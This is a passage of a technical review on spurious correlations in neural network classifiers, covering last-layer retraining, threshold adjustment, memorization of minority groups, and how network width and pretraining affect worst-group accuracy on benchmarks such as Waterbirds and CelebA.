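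The second correction keeps the classifier and moves its decision threshold. Normally a network predicts one label whenever its score exceeds a fixed threshold. Menon and colleagues used a different threshold for each value of the spurious feature and chose the thresholds on validation data. The toy classifier with weights (0.2, 1.0), which had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, shows why this can work:

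| Spurious value s | Score when c = +1 | Score when c = −1 | Threshold that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| −1 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

With a single threshold of zero, the classifier follows s. With the same weights and the two thresholds in the last column, it is right every time. But using two thresholds requires knowing the spurious feature of every new example, such as the background of a new photograph. A retrained classifier doesn't need that information once it is in use.

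The threshold correction, however, is better evidence about the network. It adjusts only one number per background, so it cannot build a new classifier from parts of the representation that the old one ignored. If it raises worst-group accuracy, the original score must already have separated the two kinds of bird reasonably well within each background.

Menon and colleagues found both corrections competitive with methods that change the training. Their result on model complexity is consistent with larger networks encoding the core feature better, but having classifiers that keep this improvement from showing in their predictions. The result does not directly test the harm from widening that Sagawa and colleagues found, because that harm appeared with reweighted groups and these networks were trained ordinarily. The closest evidence for reweighting is that the ResNet-50's accuracy on CelebA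 recovered after Hill and colleagues retrained its last layer, but this covers only one model size.

### The retraining procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues turned classifier retraining into a standard procedure, which they call deep feature reweighting. For a ResNet-50 it works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the biased training set with ordinary training. This step needs no group labels.
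2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest. Pass a held-out set with group labels through the network and store the 2,048 numbers it produces for each image.
3. Rescale each of the 2,048 features to mean zero and standard deviation one on the held-out data.
4. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
5. Fit a logistic regression to this balanced subset, adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss. To choose λ, fit on one half of the held-out data and compare worst-group accuracy on the other half.
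6. With the chosen λ, repeat steps 4 and 5 on the full held-out set for ten random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

Step 5 uses an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, unlike a squared penalty. This suits a representation in which only some features relate to the bird.

Kirichenko and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on the text datasets, all pretrained. They also varied the data for the new layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the 16-group version of CivilComments:

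| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Balanced training examples, already seen by the network | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Balanced held-out examples | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The held-out version gained 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA without changing any features. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, as expected when a classifier stops using a shortcut that works for most of the data.

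Kirichenko and colleagues found even stronger evidence by removing the minority groups before training, then using the removed examples to help fit the new last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds. Memorized minority images cannot explain those scores, because the networks saw none during the original training.

The original classifier's accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the network's features. Across eight combinations of training settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining but only from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. The network with the best original score, 76.5%, reached 89.5%, while one that started at 73.5% reached 93.1%. A gap of 10 or 20 points between a small and a large network with their original classifiers could therefore nearly disappear, or even reverse,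 once their last layers are retrained.

### Why the retraining data should be new

Retraining the last layer on data that the network has already seen works less well, especially on CelebA and CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the minority examples, whose embeddings no longer resemble those of new minority examples once the network has trained on them. A classifier fitted to these embeddings therefore faces a shifted distribution at test time. Plots of the Waterbirds embeddings confirmed the shift.

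Kirichenko and colleagues point out that Menon and colleagues retrained the last layer on training data, which affects how to interpret the result on model complexity. A wider network can memorize the minority examples more easily, which probably makes its training embeddings less representative of new images. Retraining on those embeddings would then understate what the wide network has encoded. This bias would work against large models, so a gain with size is, if anything, more convincing.

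### Separating pretraining from the biased task

A high score after retraining does not reveal where the network learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues compared ResNet-50s with different histories, always retraining the last layer on balanced held-out data:

| Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained on the biased data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Yes | No | 88.7% | 73.1% |
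| No | Yes | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all the useful features came from ImageNet. Training on the biased bird images added about four points, and a network trained only on those images did little better than guessing. On CelebA, the network learned most of the useful features from the biased portraits, even though very few of them show blond men.

These figures also help explain why Pham and colleagues found no benefit from size when they trained from scratch. Before retraining, the from-scratch networks of Kirichenko and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9% on Waterbirds and 39.8% on CelebA. Both accuracies are low, but the Waterbirds network had barely encoded the bird in a linearly readable form, while the CelebA network had encoded hair color well and its classifier underused it. The 85.0% on CelebA is almost the same as the 84.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got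 by training a wide ResNet-10 on balanced groups. This similarity makes it more plausible that their wide, reweighted networks had also encoded hair color, but the architecture and the training objective were different.

A network could in principle learn the task from the held-out data alone. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues skipped the biased training set and fine-tuned an entire pretrained ResNet-50 on the balanced held-out images, which gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. A good pretrained network therefore needs only a few hundred balanced images to do well on Waterbirds. The fair baseline for measuring what a retrained network learned from the biased task is close to 89%, not the original classifier's 74.9%.

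A control on the synthetic two-part images calls for similar caution. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on the handwritten digit in the top half, then fitted a new last layer on full images to classify the bottom half. Accuracy was 92.5% for other digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks. General-purpose visual features can let a linear classifier recognize an object the network never trained on. When the two halves had matched perfectly in training, the retrained classifier beat this control only on digits, with 99% compared with about 92%.

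### Information that a linear layer cannot read

Retraining the last layer can miss information as well as add it. Suppose the label is +1 exactly when two numbers in the representation have the same sign. The representation then determines the label, but no linear classifier gets all four combinations of signs right. A low score after retraining would wrongly suggest that the network had failed to encode the core feature.

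Retraining more than one layer is a way to look for such hidden information. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last two layers instead of only the last on balanced held-out data, accuracy stayed at 93.1% on Waterbirds and fell from 88.3% to 87.2% on CelebA. Retraining a whole block of layers lowered accuracy to 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA. These results give no sign of much extra information, though more parameters are also harder to fit with so few images.

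The frozen features still limit how much retraining the last layer can reduce reliance on texture. On images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

### More inputs, same number of examples

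Widening a network gives its last layer more input features, but the held-out set used to retrain that layer stays the same size. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues had about 500 balanced examples for 2,048 features. A linear classifier with that many inputs can fit almost any labeling of 500 examples perfectly, so the retrained layer can also memorize its training examples.

The ratio would change drastically within a single width experiment. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men, which allows a balanced subset of 728:

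| Network | Inputs to last layer | Balanced examples | Inputs per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, width 1, on CelebA | 8 | 728 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-10, width 96, on CelebA | 768 | 728 | 1.05 |
| ResNet-50, standard width, on Waterbirds | 2,048 | about 500 | 4 |
| ResNet-50, triple width, on Waterbirds | 6,144 | about 500 | 12 |

In the networks that Sagawa and colleagues widened, retraining the last layer would therefore be an easy estimation problem at the smallest width and a hard one at the largest.

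In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar analyze the case where the ratio of inputs to training examples, δ, is between 0 and 1. When δ is near 0, weighting each class by the inverse of its size works well. Above 1, a classifier can separate the data and this weighting loses its effect. The theory concerns rare classes rather than rare groups. In their model, features are Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, centered on μ for the rare class and −μ for the common one, and the classifier minimizes a squared loss.

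If the rare class makes up a share π of the data, the weight that equalizes the two classes' errors is

ρ = (1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second corrects for the number of inputs. When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples, the usual weight is 4, but the required weight is 5 at δ = 0.1, 7 at δ = 0.2 and 13 at δ = 0.3. At δ = 0.4 and above, no weight equalizes the errors. In general, the formula requires δ < 2π, so the last layer must have fewer than twice as many inputs as there are rare examples. A fixed rule for the weights would therefore work less well for a wide network than for a narrow one.

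*Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) tested last-layer retraining on image and text benchmarks and found that optimizing the importance weights helped more when the sample or the minority group was small.

Balancing the classes by discarding data removes the need for weights but not the cost of extra inputs. For balanced classes, the same theory gives an accuracy of

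Φ( s²·√(1 − δ) / √(δ + s²) ),

where s is the length of μ and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. Suppose s = 2, there are 1,000 balanced examples, and widening adds only inputs that contain no information about the label:

| Inputs to last layer | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97.0% |
| 250 | 95.4% |
| 500 | 90.9% |
| 900 | 71.6% |

The core feature is encoded equally well in every row, but the measured accuracy falls by 25 points. A wider network could therefore appear to encode the core feature less well only because its last layer is harder to fit.

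This calculation has no penalty on the weights, and adding one reduces the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues left out their ℓ1 penalty, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. These drops are much smaller than the theory's worst cases, even though Waterbirds had four inputs per example.

Real features are also highly redundant, so the number of inputs is misleading. For a ResNet-34 with 256 inputs to its last layer, Stromberg and colleagues found that three combinations of features captured 99% of the variance on CelebA. They used this effective dimension of 3 in the formula for a task in which 21% of people have straight hair. The formula gives a weight of about 3.8, the class ratio, with 1,000 retraining examples and about 5.3 with 20. In their experiment with 20 examples, the larger weight did clearly better.

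Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge that the effective dimension is a heuristic. A combination of features with little variance could still be the one that identifies blond men, and the effective dimension need not grow in proportion to width. Someone comparing networks of different widths would have to measure it for each network, or repeat the retraining with increasing amounts of held-out data until the scores stop rising.

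### The balance of the held-out set

LaBonte and others had earlier found that retraining the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy even on held-out data with unbalanced groups. If so, fresh data might help by itself, and a gain after retraining would be weak evidence about group balance or reliance on spurious features. Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining on unbalanced data can help.

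The experiments did not support their first hypothesis, which relied on *neural collapse*. In neural collapse, the embeddings of all training examples in a class converge to the class average. Under this hypothesis, the original classifier would be biased because majority groups dominate that average. Held-out embeddings would not have collapsed, and a new classifier that maximized the margin on them might treat the groups more fairly. But neural collapse did not seem to occur within the usual training time on any of the four benchmarks, and the retrained layers stayed far from the maximum-margin classifier.

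Group balance was the better explanation. Retraining did not improve on ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was more balanced. After controlling for the amount of data and group balance, Hill and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between the worst-group accuracies of retraining and ordinary training on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

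Methods that appear to work without balanced groups often balance them indirectly, as class balancing does on CelebA. Another such method, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), adjusted for class size, where p is the probability the original network assigns to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 0.99 from the same class. The original network does badly on minority examples, so they receive much of the extra weight.

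This is compatible with the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, in which held-out data worked better than training data, because both of their sets had balanced groups. New examples make the embeddings representative, but unless the groups are also better balanced, retraining on them does not further penalize the classifier for using the background.

The method of balancing the groups also matters. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got 67.7% when they retrained on all the held-out data and sampled small groups more often, compared with 88.3% for their full procedure, which discards data instead. The two versions also differed in the penalty and the averaging, so discarding data may not explain the whole difference. Still, the same network's results differed by more than 20 points, which is larger than most effects of model size in this literature. Comparing two networks' features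 therefore requires using the same held-out data, balancing method and tuning for both.

### Interpreting a gain with width

Suppose a wider network has lower worst-group accuracy than a narrow one before retraining, but higher worst-group accuracy after the same retraining procedure. Its representation must then contain at least as much usable information about the core feature, so the original deficit would have to come from the last layer's weights. This result would be convincing even with a small held-out set, because the wider network's extra inputs make its last layer harder to fit.

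The gain could come from the wide network having more features rather than better ones, since a linear classifier can combine many mediocre features into a good prediction. Retraining the last layer of an untrained network, or of a pretrained one without fine-tuning, at each width would show how much of the gain comes from the number of features. The threshold correction is another check because it uses the same few parameters at every width.

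If accuracy after retraining stayed flat or fell as width increased, the features might be worse, or the held-out set might be too small for the larger last layer. Repeating the test with different amounts of held-out data could distinguish these explanations.

Neither outcome would mean that the wide network relied less on the spurious feature with its original classifier, because retraining replaces the layer in which much of that reliance lies. The result of Menon and colleagues is evidence only that larger networks can encode the core feature better.

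## Whether a network that memorizes the minority still learns the core feature

Retraining the last layer recovers most of the lost accuracy in pretrained networks, but these networks may have learned the core feature before they were trained on the biased data. A network that starts from random weights can learn it only from the biased data. Once that network uses the spurious feature for most examples and has memorized the rest, little training signal remains for learning anything more. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues widened on CelebA almost certainly started from random weights.

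*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem in a linear model adapted from Sagawa and colleagues, in which the spurious value has a larger scale than the core value. In its illustration, the spurious attribute matches the label in 90% of the training data. The classifier uses the spurious value at first and has to shift to the core value to fit the minority, but when noise unique to each example is added, it memorizes the minority instead and never shifts. However, this model, too, receives the core value as an input, whereas a neural network has to construct the core feature itself.

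### A task with adjustable features

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a task in which they could set the difficulty of both features. The input is a list of values that are each +1 or −1. A core function of some of these values determines the label. A spurious function of other values agrees with the label in a share λ of the training examples, and the remaining values are irrelevant. They used two kinds of function:

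- A **parity** is the product of k values. Someone who knows all but one of them still knows nothing about the product, so the difficulty grows exponentially with k.
- A **staircase** is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to a product of k values. A network can learn it one term at a time, which makes it much easier than a parity of the same size.

The main experiments used two-layer networks with 100 hidden units and new examples at every step. With a 4-value spurious parity and a 10-value core parity, the network learned the spurious function first and the core function much later. With staircases of 7 and 14 values, it learned both at the same time. Simpler spurious functions generally delayed learning of the core function more. The delay changed little with the correlation strength λ until λ reached about 0.8, then grew quickly. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned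 the core function perfectly.

The delay has a simple explanation. Suppose one part of the network has learned the spurious function and uses it as well as possible. It then gives probability λ to the label that the spurious feature indicates. An example pushes on the network's output in proportion to the probability given to the wrong label, which is 1 − λ for a majority example and λ for a minority example. Since the groups make up shares λ and 1 − λ of the data, each exerts a total push of λ(1 − λ). Qiu and colleagues calculate that the push toward the core function is then 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the spurious correlation:

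| λ | Remaining push toward the core function |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 4% |

This calculation assumes new examples, which a network cannot memorize. On a fixed training set, the minority's push disappears once the network has memorized the minority examples. By the same equations, the majority would still supply its half of the push toward the core function, but the minority would no longer cancel the majority's push toward the spurious function. Memorization therefore makes the core feature harder to learn, but some push toward it remains until the loss on the majority examples is also almost zero.

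The factor 4λ(1 − λ) approaches zero as the minority disappears. This is consistent with *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, in which the core feature stays suppressed when the correlation is extreme. However, that proof assumes new examples at every step, so it doesn't involve memorization. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR, while keeping the spurious feature, when the minority share stays constant.

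Real images show a similar order of learning. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its output for landbirds on land. Its output for the background alone settled much sooner than its output for the bird alone.

### Fixed training sets

With limited data, the delay in learning the core feature can become permanent. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 parity examples, many runs never learned the core function well, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

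They also made two harder tasks. One combined a 10-value spurious staircase with a 14-value core staircase, using 60,000 examples and λ = 0.9. The other stacked two small photographs, with cat or dog as the core feature, car or truck as the spurious feature, and λ = 0.95. The paper reports correlations between predictions and labels. The table converts them to accuracy averaged over equal-sized groups, which can be higher than worst-group accuracy:

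| Task | Trained without the spurious correlation | Trained with it | Trained with it, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircases | 88% | 78% | 81% |
| Stacked photographs | 85% | 69% | 78% |

Retraining the last layer on balanced data recovered about a third of the lost performance on the staircases and about half on the photographs. The rest was probably lost in the representation, which this retraining does not change. Kirichenko and colleagues had concluded that a network's representation encodes the core feature accurately if the spurious feature is less than 100% correlated with the label or is not drastically simpler than the core feature, but a correlation below 100% was not enough here.

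### Separate neurons for the two features

Qiu and colleagues followed the weights of individual neurons in the parity and staircase tasks. Neurons that learned the spurious function early almost always kept it. Other neurons learned the core function, mainly those that had not responded to the spurious values at the start. A four-layer network showed the same division.

The network has little reason to discard the spurious neurons. Their best output is log(λ/(1 − λ)) before the network learns the core function. The best value falls as the core neurons become more confident, but their loss formula implies that it never drops below half its starting point. At λ = 0.95 it goes from 2.9 to about 1.5. On balanced data, where λ = 0.5, it is zero, so retraining the last layer on such data should remove the weight on these neurons. The average last-layer weights in the parity task changed as expected:

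| Last layer | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Retrained on biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |

The evidence for separate neurons in image networks is much weaker. There, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, then counted the neurons with substantial weight in each case. Few neurons appeared in both sets. But the sets were small, and two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the network's 2,048 final neurons, would overlap about as little:

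| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | In both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Stacked images | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |

### When the core feature is the noisier one

A network can also encode the core feature badly even with unlimited data. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) found that ordinary training learns core features well only when core noise is much smaller than spurious noise. Core noise is the part of the label that the core feature cannot predict, for instance because some labels are wrong. Spurious noise is how much the spurious feature departs from the label.

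Their theory covers a two-layer linear network. The label is a core value plus noise with variance η_core², and the spurious value is the label plus noise with variance η_spu². During training, the best prediction gives the core value a weight of

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

and the spurious value a weight of 1 − α. A network with a narrow hidden layer may store only this mixture. A retrained last layer can scale the mixture up to recover the core value, but it then also scales up the spurious value, which is pure noise once the correlation is gone.

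The effect is easy to calculate for a network with a single hidden unit and a core value with variance 1:

| Core noise (standard deviation) | Spurious noise (standard deviation) | Weight on core value, α | Core variance lost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

For wider hidden layers that are still narrower than the input, Ye and colleagues prove that if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after retraining approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error. They also prove that if the core noise is much larger, the error can be many times the lowest possible.

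Their experiments used networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they show whether training on biased data improves or damages an existing encoding. On Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues flipped some bird labels to add core noise while keeping the spurious noise, the share of mismatched backgrounds, at 5%. They then retrained the last layer and tested on correct labels. The figures below are for the worse of two groups defined by background alone, so they are not comparable with the usual four-group results:

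| Labels flipped | Pretrained features only | After ordinary training on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% |

Training on Waterbirds helped when the labels were clean and hurt once the core noise exceeded the spurious noise. Memorizing flipped labels could also damage the network's features. But in a second experiment, on images that combined a car or truck with a handwritten digit, Ye and colleagues varied the two kinds of noise separately. At a fixed level of core noise, training helped less when the spurious noise was lower, so spurious noise matters even when the number of wrong core labels stays the same.

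The usual image benchmarks meet this condition. Ye and colleagues put the core noise of Waterbirds at zero, and CelebA's hair-color labels are probably wrong much less often than gender fails to match them. The widening simulation does not meet it, because Sagawa and colleagues gave each core feature 100 times the noise variance of each spurious feature. The simulation's random features are fixed, so training cannot damage them. But a network that learned its own features from such data might encode the core feature badly, so the simulation doesn't justify assuming that widened networks encode it well.

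### Where pretrained networks store memorized examples

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the neurons that let a network fit its minority examples. It uses a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet. For each Waterbirds group, the paper finds the ResNet-50 channels whose weights have the largest gradients for that group's loss and sets one to three of them to zero. This changes training accuracy by up to 12 points in the minority groups and by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups.

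If these channels store memorized examples, removing them should affect training images much more than test images. You and colleagues compared the two after removing the channels with the largest weights, a criterion that tended to pick channels with large gradients as well. With three channels removed, accuracy changed by the following number of points:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
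|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Only waterbirds on land show the expected pattern clearly, and the 10.7-point change in that group represents just six of its 56 training photographs. Removing one channel also changed accuracy for landbirds on water more in training than in testing, by 4.9 points compared with 0.9. The CelebA result is based on many more images. Removing one channel changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for the 1,387 blond men and by less than 5 points for every other group.

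The Waterbirds network was also far from interpolating its training data. Its training accuracy was 48% for landbirds on water and 70% for waterbirds on land, so it misclassified many of the examples that a widened network would memorize.

You et al. then fine-tuned the ResNet-50 so that its representation changed less when they removed 0.01% of its channels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to as much as 57.8% on CelebA. Because they also added a new loss and extra image augmentation, the gains may not come entirely from reduced memorization.

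*FairDropout* (2025) provides more direct evidence that memorization can hide a usable core feature. Nanfack and Belilovsky trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA and, for individual training images, removed neurons until the prediction changed. Images of blond men required fewer removals than images from other groups. In about 75% of cases, removing the neurons found for one image of a blond man improved worst-group accuracy on the test set.

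Nanfack and Belilovsky next trained a network in which 20% of the channels at one layer were active for every image, while each image also had its own random selection from the rest. Worst-group test accuracy was about 45% with the image-specific channels active and about 80% when they switched those channels off, without retraining. The shared channels must therefore have encoded hair color well, even though the full network used it poorly. The result may not carry over to ordinary training from random weights, because this training method encourages such a division between channels and the benchmark from which they took their setup uses pretrained networks.

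### Width in networks trained from scratch

Apparently no one has directly measured how core-feature quality changes with width in networks trained from scratch. Qiu and colleagues varied depth and found the same behavior, but did not vary width. Theoretical arguments lead to conflicting predictions.

One argument for width is that neurons that have learned the spurious feature rarely switch to the core feature. Qiu and colleagues note that a small network could therefore run out of neurons before it learns the core function. One of their theorems guarantees that a network can learn a parity of k values if it has at least 2ᵏ·log(2k/δ) hidden units, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With δ = 5%, that is about 80 units for 4 values and over 6,000 for 10 values. This bound is loose, since networks with 100 units learned the 10-value parity, but it shows why extra width might help.

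The linear model of Ye and colleagues gives another reason. The losses in the single-unit example occur because one hidden unit has to represent both values. With two units and random starting weights, the hidden layer would almost always preserve both values separately, and a last layer retrained on enough balanced data could recover the core value exactly. A wide network might therefore score well after retraining because it kept information already in its input, without learning a better core feature.

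However, a wider network can memorize the minority more easily, which weakens the pressure to learn the core feature. Even without memorization, width does not always help. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that the network it studies fails to learn the core feature within the training time analyzed, at every width from slightly more than log⁵(d) up to a power of d, where d is the number of inputs.

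It seems more likely than not that the widened CelebA networks encoded hair color well, since a ResNet-50 trained from scratch encoded it well on the same images. It is unknown whether the widest networks encoded it better or worse than the narrowest.

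## How well pretrained backbones of different sizes encode the core feature

Izmailov and colleagues (2022) provide direct evidence of how well pretrained networks encode the core feature. They fine-tuned many pretrained networks on biased data with ordinary training and measured each network's worst-group accuracy with its original last layer. They then fitted a new last layer to held-out data and measured the accuracy again. Within the limits of the method, the second score mainly reflects how well the network encodes the core feature.

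They trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 on each of two datasets that look much less like ordinary photographs:

- **Satellite images.** The task is to identify one of 62 types of building or land use. The groups are regions of the world, and Africa and Oceania each supply only about 2% of the training images.
- **Chest X-rays.** The task is to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the sick patients already have a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, so the drain is the spurious feature.

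The results of retraining the last layer are harder to interpret on these two datasets. The held-out and test satellite images are both more recent than the training images, so the new last layer also adapts to the change over time. In the X-ray dataset, no healthy patient seems to have a drain, so the groups can't be balanced, and Izmailov and colleagues used all the held-out X-rays instead.

### Rankings before and after retraining

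Before last-layer retraining, the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 51%, from a ResNet-101 pretrained on standard ImageNet. Afterward, large ConvNeXt models did best, with ConvNeXt Large reaching 92.2%. Since no model started above 51%, ConvNeXt Large must have misclassified roughly half or more of the blond men with its original last layer.

The ResNet-101 may have ranked first partly by luck. Many of the strongest models had original scores between 40% and 50%, and the standard error is almost four points if the test set has about as many blond men as the validation set. The original scores are therefore weak evidence of which of these models is best.

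The differences after retraining were also small. A ResNet-50 reached 89.4% on CelebA, less than three points behind ConvNeXt Large, which is a much larger network with much more pretraining data. Waterbirds shows a clearer difference:

| Waterbirds | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 88.9% | 97.2% |

Retraining reduced the gap from 20 points to 6. Most of the ConvNeXt's original advantage therefore came from how its last layer used the features, although its features were also better.

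Across all the models on Waterbirds and CelebA, average accuracy on data with the same group proportions as the training set almost perfectly predicted worst-group accuracy after retraining. It also predicted worst-group accuracy before retraining fairly well, so the model rankings before and after retraining broadly agree and differ mainly among models with similar original scores.

Izmailov and colleagues used the same training settings for every model on a given dataset, and they acknowledge that these settings suited some vision transformers badly. Some low scores may therefore reflect poor tuning.

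### Different sizes within one family

None of these image comparisons isolates size. ConvNeXt and ResNet differ in design, and the leading ConvNeXt models also had more pretraining data. The plots of the image results show each model's architecture and pretraining but not its size. Only for MultiNLI do Izmailov and colleagues list results for two sizes from the same family. They used BERT and DeBERTa, a newer family of language models:

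| Model | New last layer, before fine-tuning | Original last layer, after fine-tuning | New last layer, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

The larger BERT did 4.5 points better with its original last layer and 2.8 points better with a retrained one. Better encoding of the core feature, the relation between the two sentences, can therefore account for more than half of the 4.5-point advantage. The 2.8-point advantage is also larger than the usual variation between runs, since the standard deviation after retraining was 0.3 points in similar experiments with BERT-Base.

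Before fine-tuning, both BERT models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so BERT-Large did not start with an advantage. It must have become better at encoding the core feature during training on the biased data. This is some of the clearest evidence that a larger pretrained network can learn the core feature better from a biased dataset, rather than only starting with better features from pretraining.

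The DeBERTa comparison is weaker because Izmailov and colleagues link to a multilingual version of the base model but an English version of the large one. They found that multilingual BERT-Base was 1.8 points worse than English BERT-Base after retraining. A similar difference could explain most of DeBERTa-Large's 2.5-point advantage after retraining.

They also fitted a last layer to predict whether the second sentence contained a negation word. The larger model in each family did worse, by 3 to 5 points for BERT and 12 for DeBERTa. This does not show that the larger models relied less on negation words, since a classifier can put a large weight on a feature that the representation encodes imperfectly.

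### What the backbones encode before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on Waterbirds, unlike on MultiNLI, added little to a ResNet-50's encoding of the core feature, the birds, and almost nothing to a ConvNeXt Large's. With a new last layer, a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. For a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k, the figures were 94% and 94.3%.

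Even the ResNet's gain of 4.7 points is not much larger than the variation between experiments. In different parts of their study, Izmailov and colleagues obtained between 89% and 94% from fine-tuned ResNet-50s with the same kind of pretraining. For ConvNeXt Large, the choice of pretraining data also mattered more than fine-tuning. The version that scored 97.2% was trained on ImageNet-22k and then on the standard ImageNet.

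ImageNet-22k, which Ghosal and colleagues call ImageNet-21k, includes many of the bird types in Waterbirds as categories. A network pretrained on it has already learned from labeled photographs to tell these birds apart. The labels "waterbird" and "landbird" only group the types, so a new linear layer can often solve the task by combining features learned in pretraining. A high score then shows that the network learned about birds in pretraining, but not that it can learn a core feature from data in which the background nearly always matches the label.

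Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining. The overlap also gives more reason to doubt the benefit of size that Ghosal and colleagues found with this pretraining set, since larger networks may just have learned the bird categories more accurately.

Fine-tuning helped more on CelebA. A ConvNeXt XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 88.3% without training on the portraits, and the best fine-tuned network reached 92.2%. Fine-tuning raised the ResNet-50 of Kirichenko and colleagues from 73.1% to 88.3%. The ResNet started about 15 points behind the ConvNeXt, but after fine-tuning it was only about 4 points behind the best network. Training on biased data apparently gave the smaller backbone much of the information about hair color that it had lacked.

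In many of the CelebA models, gender became harder to read from the representation during fine-tuning, yet their original classifiers still did badly on blond men. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, how well the representation encoded the spurious feature showed no consistent change.

The last layer alone can make a large difference to accuracy when the backbone is frozen. Mehta and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the unbalanced Waterbirds training set, using a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on standard ImageNet, and got 69.7%. A last layer fitted to balanced data on the same kind of frozen network gave the 88.2% above. This 18.5-point difference is about twice the 8.5-point range across their five ResNet sizes.

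### Random and pretrained starts

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Izmailov and colleagues trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, from different starting weights. One network started from random weights. The others had been pretrained on the standard ImageNet, either with its labels or with one of three methods that use only the images (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). The table shows the results after fine-tuning and last-layer retraining. For the X-rays, it gives the probability that the model scores a sick patient higher than a healthy one, computed for the group of sick patients on which the model does worse, rather than accuracy.

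| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | Satellite images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 86% | 28% | 69% |
| ImageNet with labels | 94% | 88% | 44% | 73% |
| DINO | 89% | 89% | 40% | 74% |
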